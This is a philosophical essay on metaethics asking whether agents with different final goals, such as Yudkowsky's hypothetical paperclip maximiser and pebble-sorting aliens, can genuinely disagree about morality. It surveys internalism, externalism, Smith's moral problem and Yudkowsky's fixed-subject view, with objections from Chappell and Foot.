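# Moral truths that do not move every mind: can agents with different goals disagree about morality?

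## The question and the distinctions it needs

Metaethics is the part of moral philosophy concerned with what moral claims are about, whether any are true, and how they connect with action. In ordinary ethics, people ask whether lying is wrong, while metaethicists ask what a person means by calling it wrong, what would make the claim true, and whether its truth gives a liar any reason to stop.

Most examples in the subject feature human beings, who share a good many of their concerns. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Orthogonality Thesis*, uses a stranger one. His paperclip maximiser, or Clippy, is an imagined, highly capable agent whose only final aim is that there be more paperclips. Clippy may want steel or scientific knowledge too, but only because they lead to paperclips. (Yudkowsky's title names the claim that arbitrarily intelligent agents can pursue any kind of goal.)

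Suppose Clippy and Maria can both reach the last tonne of steel wire on an island. Maria would use it to mend the flood barrier above a village, and Clippy would bend it into paperclips. Both know the tides, the strength of the wire and how many people are asleep below the barrier. They will fight over the wire, but do they disagree about anything?

Three questions are easy to run together here:

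- Which use of the wire yields the most paperclips?
- Which use of the wire is right?
- What will Maria do, and what will Clippy do?

Maria and Clippy give the same answer about the paperclips, and one need not care about paperclips to find it. In Yudkowsky's example, if aliens paid us a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip we made, we would have no special trouble working out how to make lots of them. Maria and Clippy can also agree, correctly, that Clippy will go for the wire and Maria will stand in the way.

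The story so far does not settle what Clippy thinks is right. Clippy might believe that making paperclips is right, in which case it and Maria cannot both be correct. It might accept that mending the barrier is right, but not care. It might have no opinion. Or it might use "right" to mean just "yields the most paperclips", in which case its statements and Maria's would sound opposed without contradicting each other. Philosophers also dispute whether a clash of aims alone counts as disagreement.

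*Subject matter* is important because people may differ only in vocabulary. Two people share a subject matter when their words pick out the same property or question. If one person says that the bank is muddy, meaning a riverbank, and another says that it is not, meaning a branch office, they are not contradicting each other. McPherson, in *Semantic Challenges to Normative Realism*, distinguishes such merely verbal disagreement from substantive disagreement. Anyone who says that Clippy is mistaken about morality must therefore explain how Clippy's thoughts come to be about morality at all.

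### Belief, truth and motivation

*Cognitivism* is the view that moral judgements are beliefs and that moral sentences can be true or false. For a cognitivist, "theft is wrong" expresses a belief that can be true or false, as "iron rusts" does, even if we would check the two differently. Non-cognitivists think that someone who says "theft is wrong" expresses a desire or similar attitude, much as a groan expresses pain without describing it.

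*Moral realism* is cognitivism plus the claim that some moral sentences are true, and not merely because someone accepts them. A realist can say that slavery was wrong even in a city where everybody thought it acceptable. Not all cognitivists are realists. The philosopher J. L. Mackie held that moral sentences describe properties that nothing has, so people who call acts right or wrong are always in error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) compares moral talk, as Mackie saw it, with talk about unicorns, which is meaningful even though unicorns don't exist.

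*Judgement internalism* is the view that whoever sincerely judges an act right necessarily has at least some motivation to do it. If a woman judges that she ought to keep a promise rather than stop to help a stranger, the internalist holds that she must have some motivation to keep it, and that her motivation should shift towards helping if she changes her mind about which matters more. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, present-day internalists allow that other desires can override the motivation, and that depression or weakness of will can defeat it. They deny that a clear-headed person could sincerely make the judgement and have no motivation at all.

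*Externalism* is the view that moral judgement motivates only together with some further desire or disposition, which an agent may lack. Someone can be certain that an antibiotic will cure an infection and have no inclination to take it, because she is not ill or does not want a cure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this example to show how different moral judgements seem. Externalists reply that moral judgements can also leave a person unmoved. In their view, the link between judging and caring may be very reliable in human beings, and may even rest on deep features of human nature, but it could be absent.

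*Universal internalism* is the view that moral truths would motivate every mind that understood them. It is much stronger than judgement internalism. Plato, as Mackie read him, thought philosopher-kings could be trusted with unchecked power because knowledge of the Good would by itself make them pursue it, whatever else they were inclined to do. Yudkowsky knew of no standard name for this view and called it "universalist moral internalism". He correctly added that most philosophers who call themselves internalists mean something weaker.

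Clippy shows why the two internalisms need separate names. A judgement internalist can accept that Clippy is possible, as long as she says that it makes no moral judgements of its own, however well it predicts which acts Maria will call right. The universal internalist has more trouble, because her view rules out an unmoved mind that understands the moral truth. She has to deny either that such an agent could exist or that it understands. Yudkowsky regards the denial of understanding as a dodge, since the supposed gap doesn't make Clippy's predictions any less accurate. His complaint is reasonable but not conclusive. A person blind from birth could use an instrument to predict which objects other people call red, and she would arguably still be missing something about red.

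### Thin and thick rationality

Whether it is irrational to want only paperclips depends on what "irrational" means. *Thin instrumental rationality* is skill in choosing means to whatever ends one has, without evaluating the ends themselves. The classic source is the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume. He held that a passion is unreasonable only if it rests on a belief in something that does not exist or leads the agent to choose means that will not achieve the end. Otherwise, it is not contrary to reason even to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger. By this standard, Clippy is irrational if it wrecks its own factory for a handful of clips, but not if it plans well.

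On a *thick* notion of rationality, some ends are themselves irrational, so a fully rational agent could not hold them. Someone who uses the word this way can call Clippy irrational while granting that it pursues its goal skilfully. It is hard to say what is wrong with an end without assuming the moral verdict one hoped to support. Michael Smith, a philosopher at Princeton, made a well-known attempt in his book *The Moral Problem* (1994). He required that desires be suitably general and fit into a coherent and unified set. But people can meet that requirement and still want different things, and Clippy's single desire is already unified. So Smith added a condition of convergence: everyone whose beliefs and desires were immune to reasoned criticism would have to share the desire. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), Smith judges the book's approach a dead end. He still thinks that basic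 desires can be rationally criticised, but now looks for the grounds in what it is to be an agent.

Yudkowsky has little patience with thick definitions of rationality. He argues that an agent that can build Dyson spheres, vast structures that capture a star's energy, is just as powerful whether or not a philosopher calls its goals reasonable. This seems plainly right about what Clippy will do, but it doesn't address whether Clippy is making a mistake, which is what defenders of thick rationality care about.

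### From "is" to "ought"

The problem comes from a short passage in Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature*, in the part headed *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*. Hume noticed that writers on morality begin with statements about God or human affairs, all joined by "is" and "is not", and then switch to statements joined by "ought" and "ought not" without explaining where the "ought" came from. Yudkowsky illustrates the gap with the weather. I can see through the window that the sun is shining, and I know enough about sunlight to infer that it is warmer outdoors. To conclude that I ought to go out, I need a further premise, perhaps that it is better to be warm than cold, and "better" is already the same kind of word as "ought". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy*, scholars still argue about what Hume meant by his claims about reason and morals.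 Maria and Clippy can agree on every fact about wire, water and villagers, but if no "ought" follows from those facts alone, their agreement does not settle which use of the wire is right.

Yudkowsky needs only a weaker claim than Hume's thesis, namely that we can answer some plain questions of fact without first answering any question about what ought to be. He then pictures Clippy in two ways. In the simpler picture, "makes more paperclips" plays the role in Clippy's reasoning that "better" plays in ours, so Clippy has a sort of rival ranking. In the other picture, which he thinks goes deeper, Clippy has no rival to morality. It calculates how many paperclips each action would lead to and takes the action with the highest number, and every step is a question of fact.

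The choice of picture matters because the rival-ranking version invites the argument that if Clippy is so clever and still cannot see that our ranking is better justified than its own, perhaps ours is not better justified. This argument never starts on the purely factual picture, because Clippy has not considered justification at all and so has not found the two rankings equal. We can learn about wire and paperclips by watching it bend the wire, but not whether the village matters more. The purely factual picture coherently describes a mind that does without morality. It is not yet a reason to think that morality consists of facts, and Yudkowsky leaves the nature of "better" open at this stage.

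### Three claims that are hard to hold together

Hume's thoughts about reason and desire produce a puzzle once one combines them with the way people ordinarily treat moral judgement. Smith (2023), in *The Refined Moral Problem*, restates the puzzle that gave his 1994 book its title, and Finlay (2012), in *Metaethics*, supplies the usual labels. In plain words, the claims are these:

1. Moral claims state facts (cognitivism). To judge an act right is to have a belief about an objective matter.
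2. Moral judgement has practical force (internalism). Someone who judges an act right has, other things being equal, some motivation to do it.
3. Facts alone move nobody (the Humean theory of motivation). Motivation takes a desire as well as a belief, and the two are distinct states.

Strandberg (2024), in *Smith on the Practicality and Objectivity of Moral Judgments*, describes claims of this kind as individually plausible but apparently incompatible. If cognitivism is true, Maria's judgement that it is right to mend the barrier is a belief. If the Humean theory is true, that belief is separate from any desire to act on it, so somebody could have the belief without the desire. But internalism seems to imply that nobody of sound mind could make the judgement and remain indifferent.

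All three claims have some support. When we call an act wrong, we seem to be describing it, and we argue as though one of us could be mistaken. When people change their minds about what is right, their motives usually change too. Philosophers defend the Humean theory by pointing to a difference in "direction of fit". A belief is supposed to match the world, so contrary evidence counts against it, but a desire is not at fault because the world does not yet match it. Humeans also point out that two people can both believe that giving to famine relief is a duty, though only one of them gives. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, their opponents answer that such people differ in some other belief, or that the one who gives nothing has a competing motive.

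Non-cognitivists such as A. J. Ayer and the later expressivists reject the claim that moral judgements state facts. Externalists reject internalism; Smith names Philippa Foot as the traditional example. John McDowell and other anti-Humeans reject the Humean theory and hold that a moral belief can motivate without a separate, pre-existing desire.

Relativists are harder to place. Gilbert Harman held that claims about a person's obligations depend on cooperative intentions that the speaker and the agent share, or have committed themselves to sharing. On this view there can be facts about obligations, but they are relative. Smith takes "objective" to exclude relativity, so he counts Harman as rejecting the first claim.

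Rationalists hold that if an act is obligatory, there is a reason to do it. Some of them reject the Humean theory, but Smith keeps all three claims. In his account, to judge an act right is to believe that we would all want it done if we were fully rational. The Humean theory requires that a person can hold this belief without having the matching desire, but Smith holds that she is then irrational. Moral judgements therefore reliably motivate people only if they are rational.

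Error theory is the hardest view to place in the scheme, because Mackie agreed that moral judgements are beliefs but held that they are false. Alexander Miller and Seth Whittington objected that the three claims give his view no clear place, and proposed dividing the first claim into three parts: that a given moral judgement expresses a belief about an objective matter, that it is true, and that it is justified. Smith grants that this classifies the theories better, but keeps his own version because it explains how philosophers arrive at them. For example, the traditional non-cognitivist accepts internalism and the Humean theory, and so concludes that moral judgements are not beliefs.

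"Practical force" can also mean two things. Smith distinguishes motivating reasons, the psychological states that cause an action, from normative reasons, the considerations that justify it. Clippy has no motivating reason to mend the barrier for the villagers' sake. Kant and Harman could agree on that, and on everything Clippy will ever do, and still disagree about whether it has a normative one. Kant's view implies that it does, provided that Clippy has the rational capacities of an agent, since obligations apply to such agents whatever they want. Harman's view implies that it does not, unless mending the barrier would satisfy some desire of Clippy's.

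### How philosophers divide

In late 2020 PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical work, surveyed professional philosophers on these and many other questions. Of the roughly 7,700 invited, 1,785 completed the survey. *Survey Results* reports that the following shares of respondents accepted or leaned towards each view, leaving out those who skipped the question or did not know the issue well enough.

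| Topic | Larger share | Smaller share | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral judgement | Cognitivism, 69.25% | Non-cognitivism, 20.72% | 1,636 |
| Metaethics | Moral realism, 62.07% | Moral anti-realism, 26.12% | 1,719 |
| Moral motivation | Internalism, 41.01% | Externalism, 39.33% | 1,429 |

Cognitivism and realism have clear majorities among philosophers, but the profession splits almost evenly between internalism and externalism about moral motivation. Philosophers also seem less sure about motivation. According to PhilPapers' *Moral motivation*, 11.69% were agnostic or undecided and another 6.30% found the question too unclear to answer. A further 356 people skipped it or lacked the background, compared with 66 for the question about realism. In the group of departments that PhilPapers used for comparison over time, internalism led by 34.91% to 29.75% in 2009, but externalism led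 by 33.18% to 29.63% in 2020.

These shares do not show how many philosophers are both realists and externalists. The question also read only "Moral motivation: internalism or externalism?" A vote for internalism is most naturally read as a view about people who make moral judgements. Respondents did not have to say whether a moral truth would motivate every mind that understood it.

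## Morality as one fixed question that some minds do not act on

Yudkowsky thinks there are moral truths, but he denies that they would motivate every mind that understood them. In a series of blog posts in the summer of 2008, he defended what we can call the fixed-subject view: "right", as we use it, names one fixed question, and minds with other aims do not act on the answer. On this view, Clippy need not be mistaken about morality, because its actions were never an attempt to answer the moral question.

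He came to the subject wanting to build a machine that would do what is right, which is why he keeps asking what such a machine would have to compute.

### What the word stands for

The central post, *The Meaning of Right* (2008), begins with a child tied to a railway track. If it is right to save her, then it is right to flip the switch that stops the train, to pull the string that flips the switch, and to press the button that pulls the string. Each act is right because of the outcome it helps bring about. Asked why the child should live, some people answer that she might become a great scientist, but that raises the same question about great scientists.

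Yudkowsky then describes a simple planning machine for saving children. It works forwards from the actions it can take, marking each situation it could reach, and backwards from the situations in which the child lives, marking whatever leads to them. Where the two sets of marks meet, the machine has a plan and carries it out. For this machine, "should" would stand only for "leads to the child living". In a human being, he thinks, the word stands for something of the same kind but far bigger. It covers whether everyone survived, how many people are happy, whether they control their own lives, whether there was justice, and much more. It also includes the arguments that would change our minds if we heard them. Nobody can write all of it out, and we use it all the time without being able to inspect it.

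In 2008 he called this a computation. *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, a later page on the reference site Arbital, calls it a logical function, a rule that takes a description of a situation and returns an answer, as addition takes two numbers and returns their sum. "Extrapolated volition" means that the rule is what our present way of deciding would arrive at if we knew more facts, had time to consider more arguments, and understood and controlled ourselves better.

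For example, if a friend asks for orange juice and you find only lemonade in the refrigerator, you bring the lemonade because she would want it if she knew there was no orange juice. Someone bent on revenge against the Capulets might give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to a civilisation. A campaigner against green shoes might stop if he could see how much of his zeal was bitterness towards the people who wear them.

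Arbital compares such a function with counting to show that it could be a respectable subject matter. Six apples on a table carry no label reading "six", but there are still six of them. You can miscount them, notice the mistake and correct it. There would still be six if everyone left the room. We can also explain without any mystery how brains came to follow the rule for counting. Perhaps rightness belongs to acts as sixness belongs to the apples, but under a much more complicated rule than counting.

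The comparison with arithmetic also helps when people realise that their ancestors were wrong about slavery and wonder, as they sometimes do, whether we might be wrong about everything in morality, even the value of human happiness. We sometimes miscount apples, but someone who counts badly and cannot state a single axiom of arithmetic still knows that the number of apples is not the paperclip in someone's hand. Yudkowsky similarly argues that anyone who is sure that "Do whatever Emperor Ming says" is not the whole of morality already knows something about morality.

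The rival view he has in mind treats rightness as a tiny tag attached to an act, separate from everything else about it. He says that there are no such tags, that our brains could not detect them if there were, and that it is unclear why we should care what was written on them. This is a caricature of philosophers who think moral properties are irreducible, since no serious philosopher believes in literal tags. But he is right to ask how we could detect such properties, and those philosophers have to answer him.

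Counting is a poor match in one respect. Everybody who properly follows the rule for counting gets the same result, but we cannot state the rule for rightness as we can for counting, and a person who heard the same arguments in a different order might reach a different conclusion. Yudkowsky allows for this when he says that his present values approximate the ideal ones "to whatever extent such an extrapolation is coherent". This is a large qualification, because if the extrapolation had no stable result, the word "right" would refer to nothing definite, at least on the questions where the result varied.

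### Being wrong about it

If the function does have a definite output, we can still be uncertain about it in two ways. We may not know the facts of the case, such as whether the child survived, or we may know all the facts but not have worked out what the function returns for them. The second kind of uncertainty also occurs in arithmetic. The product of 4,783 and 6,129 is already settled, but most of us would have to work it out, and some of us would get it wrong.

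This lets Yudkowsky keep what he wants from ordinary moral life. People who enslaved defeated enemies thought they should, and they were mistaken. An argument can bring out something the function already contained, and moral progress means getting closer to the function's output. Arbital adds that if a trustworthy and very intelligent machine told you that you would no longer want to eat cows after long thought, you would have learned something about whether it is right to eat them.

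The English philosopher G. E. Moore raised a well-known objection to any view that identifies goodness with something else. Whatever natural property one proposes, we can still sensibly ask whether things with that property are good. It makes sense to ask whether extrapolated volition is good, so, the objection runs, "good" cannot just mean extrapolated volition. Arbital replies that the identity need not be obvious and might take a good deal of thought and many arguments to see. *The Meaning of Right* goes further and says that if we could write out in full both the big function and what we mean by "right", the two sentences would be the same. I think the reply answers the quick version of Moore's argument, since two expressions can pick out the same thing even when people wonder whether they do. But it gives us no positive reason to accept the identity. For that, Yudkowsky relies on how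 well the view preserves the rest of what we think about morality.

### The pill that makes you want to kill

Almost everyone says that if someone slipped you a pill that made you want to kill people, killing them would still not be right. The fixed-subject view has to explain why, since it ties rightness to what goes on in our minds.

Yudkowsky says that he uses the word "right" with one blank to fill, for the act, and with the values already built in. If the word had a second blank, for a person, we would look up that person's values and apply them to the act, and killing would become right for you once the pill took effect. When Yudkowsky imagines himself after the pill, he still judges his altered self's actions by the same built-in values, and concludes that killing is wrong. His altered self might well kill people anyway, but something other than morality would then be controlling his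 actions.

In Arbital's more technical language, the function is "analytically identified" with the extrapolation of our actual minds, but it does not vary with the minds we might have had. Similarly, the metre was once defined by the length of a metal bar in Paris. If someone had stretched the bar, it would have been longer than a metre, and your desk would have stayed the same number of metres across. On this view, our minds give "right" its meaning, but changing them would not change what we now mean by it.

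In an example Yudkowsky uses elsewhere, Gandhi would refuse the pill because he can foresee that taking it would lead to murders, and he doesn't want murders. It would therefore be a mistake to reason that taking the pill does no harm because murder will be all right afterward.

The pill argument counts heavily against the simple theory that "right" means "whatever I want at the time". It does not favour Yudkowsky's view over other forms of realism, since every realist agrees that a pill cannot make murder right. It also leaves open what to say about someone who was born the way the pill would make you and who learned the word "right" among people like herself. Her word may well refer to a different function, which is why critics suspect that Yudkowsky's view is relativism after all.

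### Jackson and Railton

Philosophers had proposed similar theories before 2008. Arbital mentions John Rawls and Nelson Goodman's reflective equilibrium, the process of adjusting principles and particular judgements until they fit each other. It also names John Harsanyi, Peter Railton and Frank Jackson. Railton's and Jackson's work is the most relevant to the question of subject matter.

Jackson, an Australian philosopher, called his theory moral functionalism. He starts from what ordinary people take for granted about morality, such as that killing is usually wrong, that you ought to do what is right, and that people who judge an act right tend to be drawn towards doing it. Together these beliefs form a network in which each moral word has a role. We then imagine people improving the network through criticism and debate until it can't be improved further. "Right" names whichever ordinary,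 descriptive property fills its role in the finished version. In much the same way, police can talk about "the culprit" before they know who he is, because they know what role he played.

Jackson's theory is close to Yudkowsky's. In both, our present practice determines what we are talking about, which is part of the natural world, and we may be far from knowing what it is. But Jackson's network belongs to a community, so its speakers start out with a shared subject, provided that their debates would converge. The function described on Arbital belongs to one person at one moment, so Yudkowsky has to argue that different people's functions are near enough the same. Jackson also includes the tie between judgement and motivation in the network, though only as one part among many, whereas Yudkowsky accepts that some minds could calculate the function without caring about it.

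Railton, an American philosopher, argued that what is good for a person is what a fully informed and clear-thinking version of her would want her actual self to want. In his example, a traveller named Lonnie feels miserable in a foreign country and craves milk. He is dehydrated, and milk is hard to digest, so a better-informed Lonnie would want him to want clear fluids. The lemonade story is clearly similar. But Railton's theory lets a person's good change as the person's own make-up changes. That is acceptable in Lonnie's case, but Yudkowsky uses his pill example to rule out the same kind of change in right and wrong. Railton himself defined moral rightness by what would be rational from a social point of view that gives everybody's interests equal weight, not by what one person's better-informed self would want.

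### Pebble-sorters and correct nests

It is hard to see our own moral thinking from the outside, so in *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* (2008) Yudkowsky invented a species that cares above all about making correct heaps of pebbles and scattering incorrect ones. Its members eat, mate and trade only to sort more pebbles. They cannot say what makes a heap correct, though they feel sure which small heaps are correct.

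Three thousand years ago, a leader called Biko declared that a heap of 91 was correct, and his followers built many. Over the centuries, educated pebble-sorters came to suspect that he was wrong, and they eventually scattered every heap of 91, including Biko's original heap of gemstones. Much later, two countries fought a nuclear war over heaps of 1,957. The war ended when a philosopher set a heap of 103 beside a heap of 19. This argument persuaded even his own side, which had been building the heaps of 1,957, and they reluctantly gave them up.

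A heap is correct if it has a prime number of pebbles, one divisible only by 1 and itself. Biko's heap of 91 and the heap of 1,957 are both incorrect, since 91 is 7 times 13 and 1,957 is 19 times 103. So the pebble-sorters have a definite subject that they can be wrong about, argue about and improve at, even though they cannot state the rule. Some of their philosophers, the Heap Relativists, are therefore mistaken when they conclude from the quarrelling that no heap is really incorrect.

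In the other half of the story, the pebble-sorters are about to build an artificial intelligence. Most of them assume that anything with a brain the size of a planet would see at a glance which heaps are correct. If Biko had built an AI to make heaps of 91, they think, it would have noticed its error and rewritten its own goals. The Heap Relativists warn that it might not. Their warning is sound, but they describe the danger badly when they say the machine would *decide* that heaps of 8 are correct. A machine could know that 8 is not prime and still build heaps of 8, because nothing in its design connects primes with what it does.

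We are in the same position with the pebble-sorters' deepest question. Most readers could answer it better than any pebble-sorter and would understand the answer, but none will feel any inclination to build a heap of 13 pebbles. The pebble-sorters could complain that we miss the importance of such heaps, but we would not think we had overlooked a fact about pebbles. I find this example more persuasive than the stories about Clippy because we can check it against our own experience.

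However, the story favors Yudkowsky's view by stipulating that a single simple rule lies behind every pebble-sorter's intuitions. A commenter objected at the time that human morality is presumably much more complicated than primeness, which strains the analogy. Yudkowsky's view can accommodate a complicated rule, but it would be in trouble if some pebble-sorters tracked primes and others tracked odd numbers. The two groups would agree about heaps of 13, 8 and 23 for a long time before anybody noticed that they were following different rules.

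Yudkowsky and Nate Soares returned to the idea in 2025 with a species of bird-like aliens who find it "correct" to have a prime number of stones in their nests. In *Orthogonality*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, one of the aliens explains that thirteen really is correct and nine really is not, because these are true answers to a question her kind are born asking. She says that creatures elsewhere who pursue something else are not disagreeing with her about thirteen. She compares them with an alien with no sense of humour, since meeting one would not show that no jokes are funny.

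Such an alien could learn to work out which jokes have the property that delights us without being delighted itself. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point about a machine that wants only tiny titanium cubes. Once clever enough, it would probably be better than we are at working out which action is most moral, and it could do brilliantly in a written ethics exam, but it would still choose its actions by calculating their effect on cubes.

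Humour is a riskier comparison for morality than apples, because people who laugh at different jokes may just have different senses of humour, with no fact about which of them is right. The same alien says that the measuring stick for humour is inside us, and she also talks about preferring vanilla bird seed to chocolate. The comparison makes it easy to imagine a mind that understands something and doesn't care about it, but it also makes it easier to doubt that two people who say "funny", or "right", are applying the same standard.

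### Why no argument moves every mind

Yudkowsky has a general reason for expecting such minds to be possible. In *No Universally Compelling Arguments* (2008), he considers all the minds that could be specified in a trillion bits or fewer. A claim about all of them has about two to the trillionth power chances to be false. He therefore suggests that for any argument, however convincing to us, at least one possible mind would probably not accept it.

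The counting argument is weak on its own, because a claim about infinitely many things can be true of all of them. For example, there are infinitely many even numbers greater than 2, and none of them is prime. The important question is whether something about minds in general guarantees the result.

Yudkowsky's better argument starts from the fact that any mind accepts an argument through some physical process. Suppose a transistor in one mind signals assent by putting out plus three volts at a certain moment. We could then build a nearly identical mind that also contains a little grey man, who climbs out of a trapdoor at that moment and switches the output to minus three. Anyone who insists that a good enough argument would convince this second mind too is imagining something from outside the machine that reaches in and stops the man. Yudkowsky thinks that people who expect universally compelling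 arguments are picturing a ghost of pure reason inside every mind that can overrule its programming. He says that whether an argument compels depends on the mind that processes it.

That does show that we can build a thing that fails to assent. It doesn't show that the thing is still reasoning properly, since a mind with a built-in saboteur sounds broken. Rationalists will say the same of Clippy. *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* anticipates a cruder version of this reply, in which anything that does not reason our way is by definition not a mind. As with thick definitions of rationality, the label makes no difference to what the thing does. But for Yudkowsky's purposes Clippy is a better example than the grey man. Clippy needs no trapdoor, because it may accept every step of a moral argument as a truth about what is right and still keep making paperclips.

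The slogan cannot by itself refute moral realism, though people sometimes cite it as a refutation, because it applies to every subject. *No Universally Compelling Arguments in Math or Science* points out that Yudkowsky meant it to include mathematics and science. Suppose someone draws four red balls and one white ball from a barrel. A standard rule (Laplace's) gives a 5/7 chance that the next ball will be red. A mind that began with different assumptions could obey the laws of probability and arrive at 2/7, but nobody infers from this that there is no fact about what is in the barrel.

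According to Arbital, the theory preserves cognitivism and realism but not the common feeling that a valid moral argument ought to be able to persuade anyone who is not making a mistake. Arbital considers two ways to keep that feeling. We could say that there are no valid moral arguments, since none of them moves Clippy, but saying this would not move Clippy either. Or we could say that any *reasonable* mind would agree that paperclips are pointless, which is the thick notion of rationality again.

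### Can Bob be wrong about his own morality?

The philosopher Richard Chappell objected that Yudkowsky's account cannot explain moral disagreement. Suppose Bob says that abortion is wrong and Sally says that it isn't. On Yudkowsky's account, it seems, Bob's claim is true if the norms of his own morality, "morality-Bob", prohibit abortion. If they do, Sally can disagree with him only by denying something obvious about Bob. Since people like Bob and Sally do disagree, Chappell concluded that Yudkowsky was analysing something other than morality.

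Yudkowsky replied in *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* (2008) that two parties can disagree only if they are talking about the same thing and it is possible to be wrong about it. He takes Chappell to have ruled out error from the start by treating morality-Bob as a list of opinions that Bob could simply read out. Yudkowsky thinks of it as a compact specification whose implications take a lot of working out. He compares it to a Turing machine, a very simple theoretical computer. One such machine has only six internal states and two symbols, but it writes more than 10 to the power of 1,439 ones before it stops, so someone could have its description without knowing its output.

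So Bob can go wrong in several ways. He may falsely believe that fetuses are aware of the outside world. He may have formed his idea of a person while confused about consciousness, and would give it up if the confusion cleared. His Christian upbringing may still influence his judgment even though he now considers that influence illegitimate. Or he may think that God's word determines what is right, which Yudkowsky considers a mistake about the nature of morality that leads to false conclusions throughout the rest of Bob's moral reasoning.

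That explains how someone can be wrong about morality. It is harder to explain how two people who disagree can be talking about the same thing. Yudkowsky addresses this with a dialogue between Bob and Sally, who disagree about abortion and are unrealistically good at explaining themselves. Each thinks that most humans would agree with him or her, given the same facts and arguments. They admit that they might mean different things by "right", since neither can see the full specification behind the word. But if the two specifications are similar enough to give the same answer on abortion, small differences elsewhere don't matter. So they agree to treat it as one question until they learn otherwise, and they conclude that at least one of them is mistaken. Bob warns that if one of them were really like a paperclip maximiser underneath, they would both wrongly believe that they disagreed.

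In the comments, Chappell clarified that he did not mean that people cannot be wrong about their own commitments. He was stipulating a case in which Bob's morality does prohibit abortion, and he thinks that Bob and Sally could still disagree, even if rational argument would not move one or both of them. He wrote that denying this is a significant drawback of the theory. He also asked which empirical facts about Bob are supposed to define morality-Bob. If they are facts about what would persuade him, then a Bob too stubborn to give up an obvious inconsistency may never count as mistaken. Chappell's own view, that morality involves standards common to all fully reasonable agents, avoids this problem by no longer tying morality to Bob's psychology.

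I think Yudkowsky has the better argument about moral error, but he only partly explains how people in a moral dispute share a subject. If human beings are built alike in the relevant way, as he believes on evolutionary grounds, he can explain why most moral disputes are real disputes. That psychological assumption could be false, as he admits when he allows that Bob and Sally could turn out to be wrong. If it is false for some pair of people, his theory implies that they have been talking about different things. Chappell's intuition is that they would still be disagreeing.

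Yudkowsky tries to keep such cases rare. He says that even a psychopath shares our frame of reference if, once fully informed, he would take a pill to stop being one. A reader then asked whether ordinary people who would become psychopaths if they could share the psychopath's frame. By the same test, some ordinary people might not share ours.

A paperclip maximiser and a pencil maximiser are a clearer case. They will fight over graphite and steel, and each will do things that the other works to prevent. Yudkowsky holds that they still do not disagree about anything, because there is no single question that one answers with "paperclips" and the other with "pencils". "Should" has no meaning apart from a particular standard, and they share none, so they cannot disagree about what they *should* make either. He allows that someone could stretch the word "disagreement" to cover the case, but it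 would then apply to two agents who have nothing to say to each other. He also warns against using this as a way out of arguments with human beings. Telling someone that the two of you are merely different processes, with nothing to discuss, is an extreme claim, and finding their arguments annoying is not evidence for it.

### Ten thousand paperclips and three deaths

Suppose Maria and Clippy argue over a furnace. In act A, it runs all night and produces 10,000 paperclips, but the fumes kill three people asleep next door. In act B, it shuts down at midnight after producing 9,000 paperclips, and nobody dies. Assume that Clippy has studied human morality closely and uses "right" for the same function that Maria does.

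| Question | Maria | Clippy |
|---|---|---|
| How many paperclips does each act give? | A 10,000, B 9,000 | A 10,000, B 9,000 |
| How many people does each act kill? | A three, B none | A three, B none |
| Which act is right? | B | B |
| Which act will you choose? | B | A |

They give the same answers in every row except the last, where each reports its own choice. Their choices conflict because the furnace cannot both run all night and shut down at midnight, and that conflict could be violent. But neither believes any proposition that the other denies.

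Now suppose Maria has looked at the furnace and thinks that running it past midnight will crack the lining and spoil part of the batch, so that act A would give only 8,000 paperclips. Clippy still expects 10,000. They now disagree about how many paperclips act A would make, and at most one of them is right. An engineer who cared about neither paperclips nor people could settle the question. If Clippy accepted Maria's figure, it would switch to act B, which would give 9,000. The three neighbours would live, though Clippy would care no more about them than before.

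In another version of the original case, Clippy misreads the arguments it has been studying and concludes that a death does not count against an act if the victim is asleep and feels nothing. So it believes that act A is right, while Maria still believes that act B is. They agree about the fumes, the deaths and the paperclips but disagree about what is right, and Clippy is mistaken. Maria might even persuade Clippy of its mistake by pointing out that we think it wrong to kill a sleeping man painlessly for his money, but Clippy would still run the furnace all night.

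This last case needs a small amendment to some of Yudkowsky's own statements. He and Arbital tend to say flatly that a paperclip maximiser does not disagree with us about what is right. That holds if it has no beliefs on the subject, or true ones. A Clippy with false beliefs about what is right does disagree with us, just as we would disagree with a pebble-sorter if we thought that 91 was prime. (Judgement internalists, of course, would not count Clippy's belief as a moral judgement.)

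People with the same goals can also disagree about morality. Suppose Maria has a brother who wants to do what is right as much as she does. He thinks act A is permissible because the neighbours ignored a warning to leave, and she thinks the warning makes no difference. They share an aim and agree on the facts, yet they have an ordinary moral disagreement. So if the fixed-subject view is correct, a difference in goals neither creates a moral disagreement nor rules one out.

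## Externalist realism: moral facts whose hold on an agent depends on what the agent cares about

Before Yudkowsky set out his view on a blog, academic philosophers had already held that there are moral truths and that an agent could know them without caring about them. This position, *externalist realism*, combines moral realism with externalism. The philosophers who developed it in the 1980s looked for the meaning of "right" in facts about human needs and interests and in how people collectively use moral words, rather than in the speaker's own idealised values.

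### Foot on etiquette

People who say that a moral rule binds everybody may mean that it applies to everybody, or that it gives everybody a reason to act. The Oxford philosopher Philippa Foot distinguished these two claims in *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* (1972), where she was arguing against Kant, not anti-realism.

A hypothetical imperative, in Kant's sense, tells someone what he should do to get something he wants or to serve his interests. Suppose we tell a traveller that he should take a certain train because we think he is going home. If he turns out to be going somewhere else, we have to withdraw the advice. But if we tell someone that he should pay his debts, we don't withdraw that advice on learning that he has no wish to. Kant concluded that moral judgements are categorical imperatives, which hold whatever a person wants.

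Foot pointed out that rules of etiquette pass the same test. The rule that one should answer a third-person invitation in the third person applies even to someone who thinks it is nonsense. A club secretary who has told a member not to bring ladies into the smoking room does not take it back when he hears that the member is resigning tomorrow and doesn't care about his reputation there. Yet few people think etiquette gives every rational being a reason to act. Someone can admit that a thing "isn't done" and still ask why he should care.

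Kant's followers need to show that the moral "should" gives everyone a reason to act, and Foot could not find a good argument that it does. She wrote that a man who rejects morality because he sees no reason to obey it "can be convicted of villainy but not of inconsistency". He need not be irrational either, on Foot's thin notion of rationality, though a Kantian will not accept that notion.

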